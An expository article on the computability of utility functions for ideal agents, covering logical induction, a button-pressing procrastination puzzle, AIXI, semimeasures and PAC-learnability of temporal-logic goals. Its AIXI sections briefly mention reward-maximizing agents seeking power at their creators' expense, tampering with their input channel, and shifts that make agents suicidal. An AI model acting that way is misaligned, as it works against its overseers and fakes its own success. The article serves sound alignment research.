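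To see why, let U be the true utility and δ a small positive number. For a large enough N, some utility W that depends only on the first N days differs from U by less than δ² on average. From day N on, the agent knows W exactly, so its error about U is at most the actual distance between U and W plus the distance it currently expects. The actual distance reaches δ with a probability of less than δ, since otherwise its average would be at least δ². The expected distance behaves like the price of a ticket that pays out the actual distance at the end and always trades at its expected value. The ticket costs less than δ² at the start. If its price had a chance of δ or more of ever reaching δ, buying it and selling at that point would make a profit on average, which is impossible when trading at fair prices. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the agent's error therefore stays below 2δ from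 day N on, and we can make δ as small as we like.

The law applies even to the wish that someone press the button infinitely often, which is not limit-computable. Suppose the person at the button is equally likely to be a coin tosser, who tosses a fair coin every day and presses if it lands heads, or someone losing interest, who presses on day n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With probability 1, a coin tosser presses infinitely often and someone losing interest presses only finitely many times. The expected utility is therefore 20q − 10, where q is the probability, given the record so far, that the person is a coin tosser. A program can easily compute this value, which is −9.93 after ten days without a press and less than a trillionth below 10 after ten presses in a row.

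No rule for guessing from prefixes can converge to the right value of this utility on every history, so these expectations must fail on some histories. One such history has presses on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. From day 100 on, the expected utility is nearly 10 after each press and falls back to nearly −10 before the next, forever. Lévy's law allows this because the agent's prior, its initial probability distribution, gives that history a probability of 0, even though a short program could generate it.

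A broader prior would help, because the law guarantees convergence on any single history to which the prior gives a positive probability. But every computable prior gives a probability of 0 to some histories that a program can generate, so the agent lacks the guarantee on them. Given a computable prior over strings of 0s and 1s, a program can build such a history by always adding a symbol to which the prior gives a chance of at most 2/3. The first n symbols then have a probability of at most (2/3)ⁿ, so the whole history has a probability of 0.

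Lévy's law also provides no rate of convergence, and sometimes no program can compute one. Suppose someone tosses a coin every day while a computer runs all programs in turn, a few more steps each day, and reports at most one newly halted program a day. If it reports program k, that day's toss adds 2⁻ᵏ to the history's utility for heads and subtracts 2⁻ᵏ for tails. Later tosses add zero on average, so the expected utility is always the total so far, which is easy to compute. Suppose a program could also compute, for each k, a day from which the total will probably stay within a third of 2⁻ᵏ of its final value. A report of program k after that day would certainly move the total by 2⁻ᵏ, so no such report can come. We could then solve the halting problem by checking whether program k has been reported by that day.

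### A random program at the button

All these examples use probabilities that are easy to add up. Demski acknowledges that a very complicated prior could make the expectations extremely difficult to compute. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, showed in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the expectations can be impossible to compute, even when the process that presses the button is simple. She asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable.

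In her example, someone chooses a random program by tossing a fair coin for each of its symbols. The language is prefix-free (no complete program is the beginning of another), so a program of L symbols has probability 2⁻ᴸ. If the program halts after n steps, it presses the button on day n. We can simulate this process quickly by tossing the coin whenever the machine needs another symbol. We can also compute the probability of any finite record, because the machine reads at most n symbols in n steps and we can try every possible sequence of them.

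But the probability that the program ever presses the button is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs that halt. This sum is Chaitin's constant, Ω. The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which no program can compute.

Suppose we knew the first n binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs in parallel, adding 2⁻ᴸ to a total whenever a program of L symbols halted, until the total reached the number formed by those digits. The total would then be less than 2⁻ⁿ below Ω. A program of n or fewer symbols contributes at least 2⁻ⁿ, so none that was still running could halt. A program that computed Ω would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

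The chance of a press remains uncomputable however long we wait. If Ωₙ is the probability that the program halts within n steps, the chance that a press will still come after n days without one is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). We can compute Ωₙ, so computing this chance for any single n would give us Ω. The chance falls to 0 as n grows, as Lévy's law requires, but no program can compute how fast.

If the utility function is computable and each day has finitely many possible events, expected utility is computable under every computable prior. For any required accuracy, a program can find the horizon, list all histories up to it, and add up their values weighted by their probabilities. Demski's proposal doesn't guarantee this, because whether the expectations are computable depends on the preference and the beliefs together.

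Kosoy's example shows that a computable agent can't always have coherent expectations, but it doesn't show that such an agent has to choose badly. Suppose an agent can press the button itself, which lowers its utility by c, or leave it to the random program. Pressing is worth 10 − c and leaving is worth 20Ω − 10, so leaving is better if Ω is greater than 1 − c/20. If leaving is better, the agent can eventually confirm this by running programs. It can also lower its upper limit for Ω by proving that some programs never halt, but no list of true axioms that a program can generate will ever narrow the range to a single number. If the remaining range has width w, an agent that chooses as if Ω were any number in that range loses at most 20w. It would need to know Ω exactly to choose correctly for every possible c, but it can avoid large mistakes when w is small.

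Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities. She is wary of generalizing for its own sake, and thinks researchers should first thoroughly understand the simplest interesting case, agents with computable utilities, which they don't yet. That is a sensible order for research. But the wish that a language never die out isn't a generalization made for its own sake, and whether people have such wishes doesn't depend on how well researchers understand the computable case.

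Kosoy agrees with Demski's other complaint about reductive utility. If utility is a function of physical configurations, an agent has to redefine its goals whenever its theory of physics changes. She thinks Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. A full one would have to explain what language the agent uses for its propositions and how observations change their desirability. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with a version based on imprecise probabilities, though she acknowledges that it has drawbacks too.

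### Prices for undecided statements

Demski would rather rely on logical induction than on Jeffrey's axioms. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Prices change daily while a slow process lists theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can exploit.

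For example, suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 together, even though neither statement is ever settled. If the prices stayed that low, the trader could repeat the purchase forever. In the limit, the two prices must therefore add up to at least $1.

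Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Their algorithm merges all the fast traders into one, giving less and less money to those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gains never reach a dollar.

In this framework, a logically uncertain variable replaces the utility function. Such a variable is a formula that the axioms prove has exactly one value, though they may not determine which. One of the paper's examples is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". The utility of a button that a known program controls has the same form but a different scale. To estimate a variable X between 0 and 1 on day n, the inductor averages the prices of n statements: X > 0, X > 1/n, and so on up to X > (n − 1)/n.

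These estimates always converge as the inductor computes for longer, but not necessarily to the truth. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader could buy one share for 50 cents when the price falls to a half, another for 25 cents when it falls to a quarter, and so on, never spending more than a dollar. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and the axioms would never rule out that all of them pay out.

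Suppose that the program controlling the button never presses it, and that the axioms can't prove this. The price of "the program presses the button some day" stays above 0 forever. If it settles at 0.3, the expected utility settles at −4, although the true value is −10.

This doesn't contradict Lévy's law, which assumes that the full record of days determines the utility. That assumption fails for a logical inductor, because the axioms can't exclude a press on a nonstandard day, one that is later than every ordinary day. The inductor does learn not to expect a press soon. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "the program presses the button within f(n) days" converges to 0. But it still ends up giving a 30 percent chance to the program pressing the button eventually.

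Logical induction gives a partial answer to Kosoy, who remained unconvinced by it. It always provides an estimate of Ω, but if the axioms are true, the estimate converges to a number that is too high. The inductor's confidence that a program halts converges to 1 for every program that does, since its halting is provable, but for some programs that never halt it converges to a positive number. As with the machine that pays if it halts, a cruder method gets the limit right. It runs all programs and adds up the probabilities of those that have halted. The inductor is useful for its earlier estimates, but no computable function can bound how long it takes to become confident of each provable statement, since such a bound could be used to decide which statements are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions.

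### Trusting one's later self

The button puzzle began as a problem about trust. It involves an endless line of agents, one for each day. Each gets 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

An agent in this line can reason as follows. The next agent will either press or find a proof that someone after it will. I trust its proofs, so someone after me will press, and I don't have to. Every agent can reason like this, so nobody presses, and all of them have proved something false. This happens only if the line is endless, because the last agent in a finite line would have nobody to rely on and would press. The problem matters for AI design because a system that builds its own successor needs some basis for trusting the successor's reasoning, and the most obvious kind of trust leads to this result.

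Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Let pₙ be the probability that agent n or a later one presses. If agent n does nothing, pₙ must equal pₙ₊₁. If nobody ever presses, any constant value, such as 0, 0.85 or 1, satisfies all these equations. Ordinary probability theory rules out a constant positive value, because the probabilities of a first press on each day must add up to the probability of any press, so the probability of a first press after day n shrinks to 0 as n grows. This is why the expected utility in the table falls. Jeffrey's formula alone doesn't rule out a constant positive value, because it divides a proposition into only finitely many parts.

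Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's current estimate of a quantity approaches its current expectation of its own later estimate. Roughly, if it learned that it would later assign a statement a probability above 95 percent, it would now assign that statement at least 95 percent. It can also handle self-referential statements designed to trap it. For a series of statements of the form "on day n, the probability assigned to this statement will be below 80 percent", its probabilities converge to 80 percent. But an agent that assigns a probability of 0.85 every day to ever pressing the button fully meets the requirement that today's estimate match tomorrow's.

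Demski concludes that an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever. In the simplest version of the puzzle, pressing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 20p − 10, where p is the agent's probability that it will press later, so the agent presses now if it has any doubt that it will press later. If waiting also brings a bonus of b, the agent waits when b + 20p − 10 is greater than 10, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − b/20. With a bonus of 4, it waits whenever p is above 0.8. If p settles at 0.85 and the same bonus is available every morning, it never presses.

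The traders don't correct this price because selling at it every day doesn't count as exploiting the market. A trader who sells one share of "the agent will press some day" at 85 cents every day gains 85 cents a share if the agent never presses and loses 15 cents a share if it does. The theorems never rule out a later press, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit, and exploitation requires them to stay bounded.

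The outcome is different if b, now the value of all the bonuses still to come, falls to 0. The probability the agent needs to justify waiting then rises towards 1. If the agent never pressed, true axioms couldn't prove that it would press, so p would converge to something below 1. On some day p would be too low to justify waiting, and the agent would press, though perhaps after an enormous delay. An agent whose utility over whole histories is bounded can't be offered the same bonus every day, because the bonuses would add up to more than any bound. The agents at risk of waiting forever are those with unbounded utilities and those that weigh the day's convenience afresh each morning, as people do when they keep putting off writing a will.

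Demski considers this an alignment problem, because such a system might examine its own decision-making as carefully as it could and still be wrong. He asks how people could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake. They can't show on any given day that its expectation was false, because it may still press the button later. They could train it to press the button by a certain date, but that would teach it a preference with a deadline, which is computable and is not the preference they have.

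## Ideal agents that pursue semi-computable utilities

In Kosoy's example, the agent knew exactly how the button worked and still couldn't compute its expected utility. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world has a harder task, because it must average over every way the world might work. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that does this to maximize rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the rewards with utilities on whole histories, including some utilities that no program can evaluate.

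### AIXI and its missing probability

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which here includes a reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as treating every computable environment as possible and giving simpler ones exponentially more weight. An environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Environments that predict the percepts badly lose weight as the record of actions and percepts grows. AIXI follows the policy (a rule that gives an action for every possible record) with the highest expected discounted reward across all the weighted environments.

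Forming this mixture requires a list of the programs that describe environments. Some of them print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No program can detect all of these, so they have to stay on the list. In Wyeth and Hutter's simplest example, there is a 1/2 chance that no symbol ever appears, and otherwise fair coin tosses produce an endless string of 0s and 1s. The history then starts with 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so these probabilities add up to only 1/2. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Unlike an ordinary probability distribution, it can lose probability as a string grows longer, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains.

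A program can approach the mixture's probabilities from below, because running all the environments for longer reveals more of their output. Predictions are harder to approximate, because the probability of the next percept, given the record so far, is a ratio of two of these probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that these predictions are therefore not semi-computable, but are still limit-computable.

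### How hard it is to find the best action

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) ask how far AIXI is from being computable. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approach its choices and the ideal could not guide practical research.

They first show that AIXI is never computable. If it were, someone could write an environment that runs AIXI's own program to predict each action. The reward is 0 until the agent first deviates from a prediction, and 1 at every step after that. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight, w. As AIXI kept acting as predicted and receiving no reward, its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But its observations would always be consistent with this environment, so deviating would always be worth at least w. AIXI's policy would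 therefore no longer be the best one, which is a contradiction.

Ties make exact optimality harder still. Suppose a program's estimates of the values of two actions both converge to 0.5, but which estimate is higher keeps changing forever. Either action would do, but a program that always picks the one with the higher estimate never settles on one. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem. Its program can keep its current choice until the other action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2. Once both estimates have nearly settled, a lead of that size can't reverse, so the program eventually stops switching.

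The other difficulty comes from the original definition of AIXI's value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative. It adds up the rewards through step m, weights the total by the probability that the history lasts at least that long, and lets m grow. Rewards in a history that ends therefore count for nothing. In one of their examples, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that uses the iterative value chooses β. Calculating this value requires knowing which histories last forever. That is a second-level question because, for every step, there must be a later moment at which the environment's program prints the next percept.

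The recursive definition instead weights each reward by the probability that the history reaches it. If no reward is negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approximate the total from below.

| Agent with an infinite horizon and discounting | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with the iterative value | At most Δ₄, and not limit-computable for some programming languages | At most Δ₃, and not limit-computable for some programming languages |
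| AIXI with the recursive value | At most Δ₃, and not computable | Limit-computable |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |

Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the levels above Δ₂, the limit-computable level. The programming language matters because AIXI uses it to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter leave open whether an exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value can be limit-computable, but they show that in a particular environment an exactly optimal recursive agent is not limit-computable. Settling for near-optimal actions sacrifices little, since ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

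In all these results, the utility itself is computable, because a program can read the rewards off the percepts, discount them and add them up. Restricting an ideal agent to computable utilities therefore doesn't make the agent computable, so the difficulty of finding the best action is a weak reason to exclude uncomputable ones.

### Utilities on whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter worry that AIXI, because it maximizes reward, would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, even at their expense. They therefore let the utility be a function of the whole history, which may or may not include rewards.

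This doesn't remove every reason to cheat. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) had already proposed a version with a utility function, because ordinary AIXI would, if it could, tamper with its input channel to observe only good things. But Wyeth and Hutter's histories still contain only actions and percepts, so if an agent values reports that people still speak Welsh, forged reports will satisfy it. De Blanc compares this kind of assumption to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The examples below assume that the percepts are accurate.

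A best policy exists whenever the utility is continuous. Without continuity there may be none, as with the agent that can claim 1 − 1/t on day t. Never claiming is worth 0, but histories that match it for a very long time before the agent claims are worth almost 1. Policies that wait longer before claiming have values closer to 1, but the policy they approach is never to claim at all. With a continuous utility, the values of improving policies converge to the value of the policy they approach.

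The button preference can also have no best policy. Suppose the agent has only one attempt, and the button works on day t with probability 1 − 1/t. Pressing on day t has expected utility 10(1 − 1/t) − 10/t, or 10 − 20/t, so pressing a day later is always better, but never pressing has utility −10. In the original puzzle, where the button always works, pressing at once is a best policy. A discontinuous utility may therefore have a best policy in one environment and none in another.

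The wish that Welsh never die out is also discontinuous, but it always has a best policy if there are finitely many actions and percepts at each step and no probability is missing. Suppose a series of policies has survival probabilities approaching s, the highest that policies can reach or approach. Some of these policies agree with one another in more and more situations, and so converge to a limit policy. For any N, the later ones act just like the limit policy through day N, so the limit policy's chance of keeping Welsh alive through day N is at least s. Since this holds for every N, its chance of keeping Welsh alive forever is also at least s, which makes it a best policy. The agent can't gain by postponing its efforts here, because the last speaker might die on any day.

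### Death or ignorance

When some of the probability is missing, an agent can't calculate an expected utility until it decides what utility to assign to the missing part. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent then needs a utility for finite histories, and the usual choice is the sum of the rewards it received before the history ended.

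Wyeth and Hutter prefer to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. When a program stops printing percepts, one of the agent's hypotheses has stopped making predictions, and the world may continue in any way. They therefore consider every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. Such a set of distributions, which represents what an agent doesn't know, is called a credal set.

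They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalization of expected value named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility u that is never negative and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the weight that ν gives to the set of histories worth at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the expected utility. For the semimeasures here, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set, provided that u is bounded. An agent that maximizes it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

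The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount on step t is 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under both interpretations, because no probability is missing.

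Now suppose the agent always chooses action 2. The history ends after exactly t rewards with probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. If the ending means death, the agent keeps only the rewards it has received. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step, because 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards.

| Rewards before the end | Probability | Worth if the agent dies | Worth with the worst continuation |
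|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| t | 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | 2 − 2¹⁻ᵗ | 2 − 2⁻ᵗ |
| Average over all t | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last average is 2 − (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter give the value 2/3 for the death interpretation and note that the Choquet integral is higher. At 4/3, it is high enough to reverse the ranking. An agent that interprets the missing probability as death chooses the safe option, while one that assumes the worst about the unknown takes the risk, because the worst outcome it considers possible still yields 1 per step.

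Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards changes this result, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. The worst continuation then gives 0, so the risky policy is worth 2/3 under both interpretations and the safe policy is better. Oddly, the agent's choice can depend on whether the list includes a reward it will never receive. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral always equals the recursive value when rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards.

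The death interpretation has a similar weakness, because it assigns a value of 0 to everything after death. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 a reward of −1. The safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the agent chooses the risky one, partly because an early death spares it further losses. Martin and colleagues show that such a shift can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. By contrast, the Choquet integral of each policy falls by 3, to −2 and −5/3, so their ranking stays the same.

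Wyeth questioned both interpretations in an earlier essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. AIXI's hypotheses describe a stream of percepts, not the machine AIXI runs on. Histories tend to end after prefixes that a short program can describe, many of which have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed but its percepts to continue, since it might predict an endless stream of blank ones. These are good reasons to doubt that missing probability measures the risk of death.

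But ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst, and Wyeth saw no obvious philosophical reason to do so. A reader replied that an agent can't improve what it can't predict, so those parts of the future will probably go worse than the parts it controls. This supports some pessimism, but not the assumption that everything unknown will go as badly as possible. Wyeth also gives a technical reason for expecting the worst. For some utilities, a short program can behave normally until a certain simple prefix appears and then produce the worst possible continuation, so AIXI's mixture gives that continuation substantial weight. But a similar program can sometimes produce the best continuation, so the argument may instead support weighing the worst case against the best. Worst-case reasoning does have practical uses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For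 Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a version of it to learning agents.

A third possibility is Solomonoff normalization, named after Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. It gives the missing probability to the hypotheses that still make predictions. In the perilous environment, every reward that action 2 yields is 2, so after normalization the risky policy is worth 2. The same program and rewards therefore give a value of 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the agent treats the missing probability.

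### Approaching the value from below

One clear advantage of the Choquet integral is that it can keep the value of the best policy lower semi-computable. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for utilities that are continuous, lower semi-computable and never negative. For each prefix, a program can approach the lowest utility of any continuation from below. It can do the same for the mixture's probabilities and combine the two into rising estimates of a policy's value. By working on all policies in turn and keeping the highest estimate so far, it approaches the value of the best one.

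The theorem covers some uncomputable utilities, such as the continuous utility that adds 2⁻ᵗ for a press on day t if program t halts. A program can approximate this utility from below by running all the programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ᵗ for a press on day t once program t halts. An ideal agent can pursue this utility without ever knowing which of the programs still running will halt.

Under the death interpretation, the proof can fail even if the utility is computable. The probability that a history ends at a given prefix is the probability of the prefix minus the total probability of its one-step extensions. A program can approach both quantities from below, but its estimate of their difference can go up or down. This causes no trouble when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the two interpretations then agree. If we make all those rewards negative, a program can typically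 approach the value only from above.

The theorem doesn't cover the button preference, which is discontinuous, but a program can still approach a policy's value under that preference from below. Adding 10 to the utility makes a press worth 20 and no press worth 0. In the worst case, any probability that goes missing before a press is assigned to histories in which nobody ever presses. A policy's value is therefore 20 times the sum, over all days, of the mixture's probability that the first press comes on that day. Every term in that sum is lower semi-computable, so the sum is too. Kosoy's random program is a special case, in which the sum is Ω.

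The wish that Welsh never die out is much harder for this agent. Suppose an environment reports on day n that people still speak Welsh, but only after some program q has halted on input n. If q halts on every input, the reports continue forever and the wish is worth 10. If q fails to halt on some input, the reports stop. The worst continuation is then that Welsh dies out, so the wish is worth −10. Whether a program halts on every input is a second-level question, so no program's guesses can converge to the right value for every q.

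An agent that assumed the best about the unknown would have the opposite problem. A program could approach the value of the wish for Welsh from above, but the button preference would move up to the second level. So pessimism has a computational advantage only for wishes that something happen. This matters for a theory of human preferences because people also wish for things to last.

Even where the theorem applies, a lower bound has limited use. At any moment, a program can name a policy and a worst-case expected utility that the policy is sure to reach. It can't confirm that one policy is better than another, because its estimate for the other may still rise. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly improve on the near-optimal agents of Leike and Hutter, which need only limit-computable values. When an agent revises its beliefs, it divides by the probability of the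 record so far, which often destroys lower semi-computability. The agent can avoid that division by keeping to the policy it chose at the start. It can also rank its remaining options by their undivided values, since dividing them all by the same number would not change their order.

### Unbounded utilities

A continuous utility over finitely many symbols is bounded, so Wyeth and Hutter's expected utilities are always finite. Without a bound, the expected utility over all computable environments usually fails to converge. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for a simple case in which the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an untried input and receives utility from the output. It gives every computable function that fits its data a positive probability, and a program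 can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. If the utility is computable, its expectation converges exactly when the utility is bounded.

The proof uses a function similar to the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on the chosen input, ignoring programs that don't halt. For any computable function, B(n) is larger for infinitely many n. For each program n that sets a record, we can write another that fits all the agent's data and produces an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(n). The probability of this new hypothesis is at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function. Since q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

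In the 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. As in the 2007 paper, the expectation can fail to converge even if the utility is not computable. This happens if a program can read certain prefixes of a history and compute lower bounds on utility that hold however the history continues, and these bounds grow without limit. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can also compute such upper bounds, and they fall without limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

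Suppose someone gives a history one point for every generation that speaks Welsh. A prefix with a thousand such generations guarantees at least a thousand points, so de Blanc's condition holds. Even if we leave out the histories in which Welsh survives forever, teaching children Welsh and burning every Welsh dictionary both have infinite expected utility, so the agent has no way to choose between them. The button preference avoids this problem because its only values are 10 and −10. A wish that Welsh survive forever, with the same two values, avoids it too, but treats extinction in 2100 as no worse than extinction in a million years, which is probably not what the person wants.

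De Blanc suggests a bounded utility as the simplest solution. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts. Finally, de Blanc suggests an uncomputable utility that is unbounded but grows slowly, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts. This works with de Blanc's example prior, which gives program number i a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, because the complexity of the program's output grows only about as fast as log i.

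It doesn't work with AIXI's weights. Consider the histories that consist of n ones followed by zeros forever. Up to a constant, such a history is as complex as the number n, so its complexity is at most about log n + 2 log log n (base 2), and its weight is at least about 1/(n (log n)²). Its weight times its complexity is then at least about 1/(n log n), and these terms sum to infinity over all n. Uncomputability is therefore not a general way around de Blanc's result, and a bounded utility function is the safer choice for an agent like AIXI.

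### Utilities higher in the hierarchy

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They still want a philosophical justification for whatever rule handles the missing probability, and they plan to study utilities at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Those would include wishes that researchers find a cure and never lose it, or that people keep making new music forever. Such a utility is bounded, so it has a well-defined expectation under any ordinary probability distribution. But it is neither continuous nor lower semi-computable, so their theorems don't guarantee that a best policy exists or that a program can approach its value.

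Wyeth had not posted a sequel about semi-computable utilities by mid-August 2026, but two existing posts supply tools for one. *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, from June, introduces a paper with Hutter about how far functions of real numbers can be from computable. The paper helps determine, for example, how high in the hierarchy a value lies when it is calculated by adding and multiplying uncomputable probabilities.

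The August post, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, proves that AIXI could work without missing probability. Wyeth's procedure turns every program into an ordinary probability distribution. It runs the program in stages and records the bounds the program gives on the probability of each string. If the program gets stuck or gives inconsistent bounds, the procedure stops adding bounds and picks a distribution that satisfies those recorded so far. If a program already computes a distribution, the procedure leaves that distribution unchanged. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program is stuck for good, so the conversion and the resulting mixture are only limit-computable.

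The new mixture's predictions are only limit-computable, but so are those of AIXI's usual mixture, so a learning agent loses little that it needs by switching. Under the new mixture, no history ends early, so the agent doesn't have to choose between treating an early ending as death and treating it pessimistically. The new mixture predicts almost as well as any computable predictor in the long run, but the usual mixture does better on some endless sequences.

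## Learning to pursue a goal that depends on the whole future

AIXI chooses well on average across environments, with simpler ones given more weight, but it may choose badly in an environment it considered unlikely. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error, often want a guarantee that holds in every environment of a certain kind. In this setting, the agent knows its goal from the start and is uncertain only about its environment.

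### A guarantee for every environment

The environments are finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have finitely many states and actions. The agent always sees its current state and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent knows the possible states and actions but not the probabilities, which it learns about by acting and observing the next state. It can return to the starting state at any time. Eventually it must stop and commit to a policy.

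A policy is ε-optimal if its expected utility is within ε of the highest value that policies can reach or approach. A learner can't guarantee that it will find such a policy, because the events it has seen may be unrepresentative. Yang and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard. A goal is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for every ε and δ, a learner can find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP. The number of steps this takes must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The definition doesn't limit how fast this number grows, so it may be enormous.

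### Why computable goals are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that every computable goal is PAC-learnable. A computable utility over finitely many symbols has a single horizon for each accuracy, so the learner first computes the horizon H for accuracy ε/3. It then simplifies the utility by ignoring everything after step H. For each record of H steps, it picks an arbitrary continuation, such as the same state and action repeated forever, and gives the resulting history's value to every history that starts with that record. The simplified utility is always within ε/3 of the original.

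The simplified utility still depends on the whole record, whereas standard learning algorithms require a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action. This requirement is met by treating the entire record so far as the state. The reward is 0 until step H, when the agent receives the value of its record. This is an ordinary problem of maximizing total reward over a fixed number of steps, and Dann and others published an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for such problems in 2019. If that algorithm finds a policy within ε/3 of the best one for the simplified utility, the policy is ε-optimal for the original utility. Learning adds an error of at most ε/3, and the simplified utility may be up to ε/3 too high for the learned policy and up to ε/3 too low for the best one, so the total error is at most ε.

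This learner is impractical because, with the 459-step horizon from the discounting example, two states and two actions allow 4⁴⁵⁹ records, or about 10²⁷⁶. The theorem is still useful because it can show that a goal is learnable without anyone designing an algorithm for it. One example is a goal defined by a "reward machine", a small automaton that keeps track of past events, so that a robot's reward for reaching a place can depend on whether it walked through fire on the way. Because the machine discounts its rewards, a program can compute the total to any accuracy, so the theorem shows that the goal is learnable.

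The converse of the theorem is false, because some uncomputable goals are learnable. Yang and colleagues give the example of a utility function that assigns 0 to the history abaabaaab…, in which each run of a's is one longer than the last, and 1 to every other history of a's and b's. This function is discontinuous at that history, so it is uncomputable. But a policy that looks only at the current state produces that history with probability 0 in any finite MDP, since producing it requires counting ever higher. Every such policy is therefore optimal, which makes the goal trivially learnable.

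A less artificial case is the continuous utility that adds 2⁻ᵗ for a press on day t if program t halts. Yang and colleagues show that continuity is enough for learning if the learner can consult an oracle that returns the exact value of any history. So a learner with this goal can get all the experience it needs in a bounded number of steps, but it has no general method for finding out which programs halt.

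### Two worlds that look alike

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer systems, is a language for statements about endless sequences of events. Its formulas combine facts about single steps with words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The button preference is "eventually, someone presses". The wish for Welsh is "always, someone speaks Welsh", and the wish for endless new music is "always, eventually, someone writes new music". Researchers began to give learning agents goals in LTL because it is hard to write a reward function that captures what the designer wants.

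None of these three goals is PAC-learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether the goal is met.

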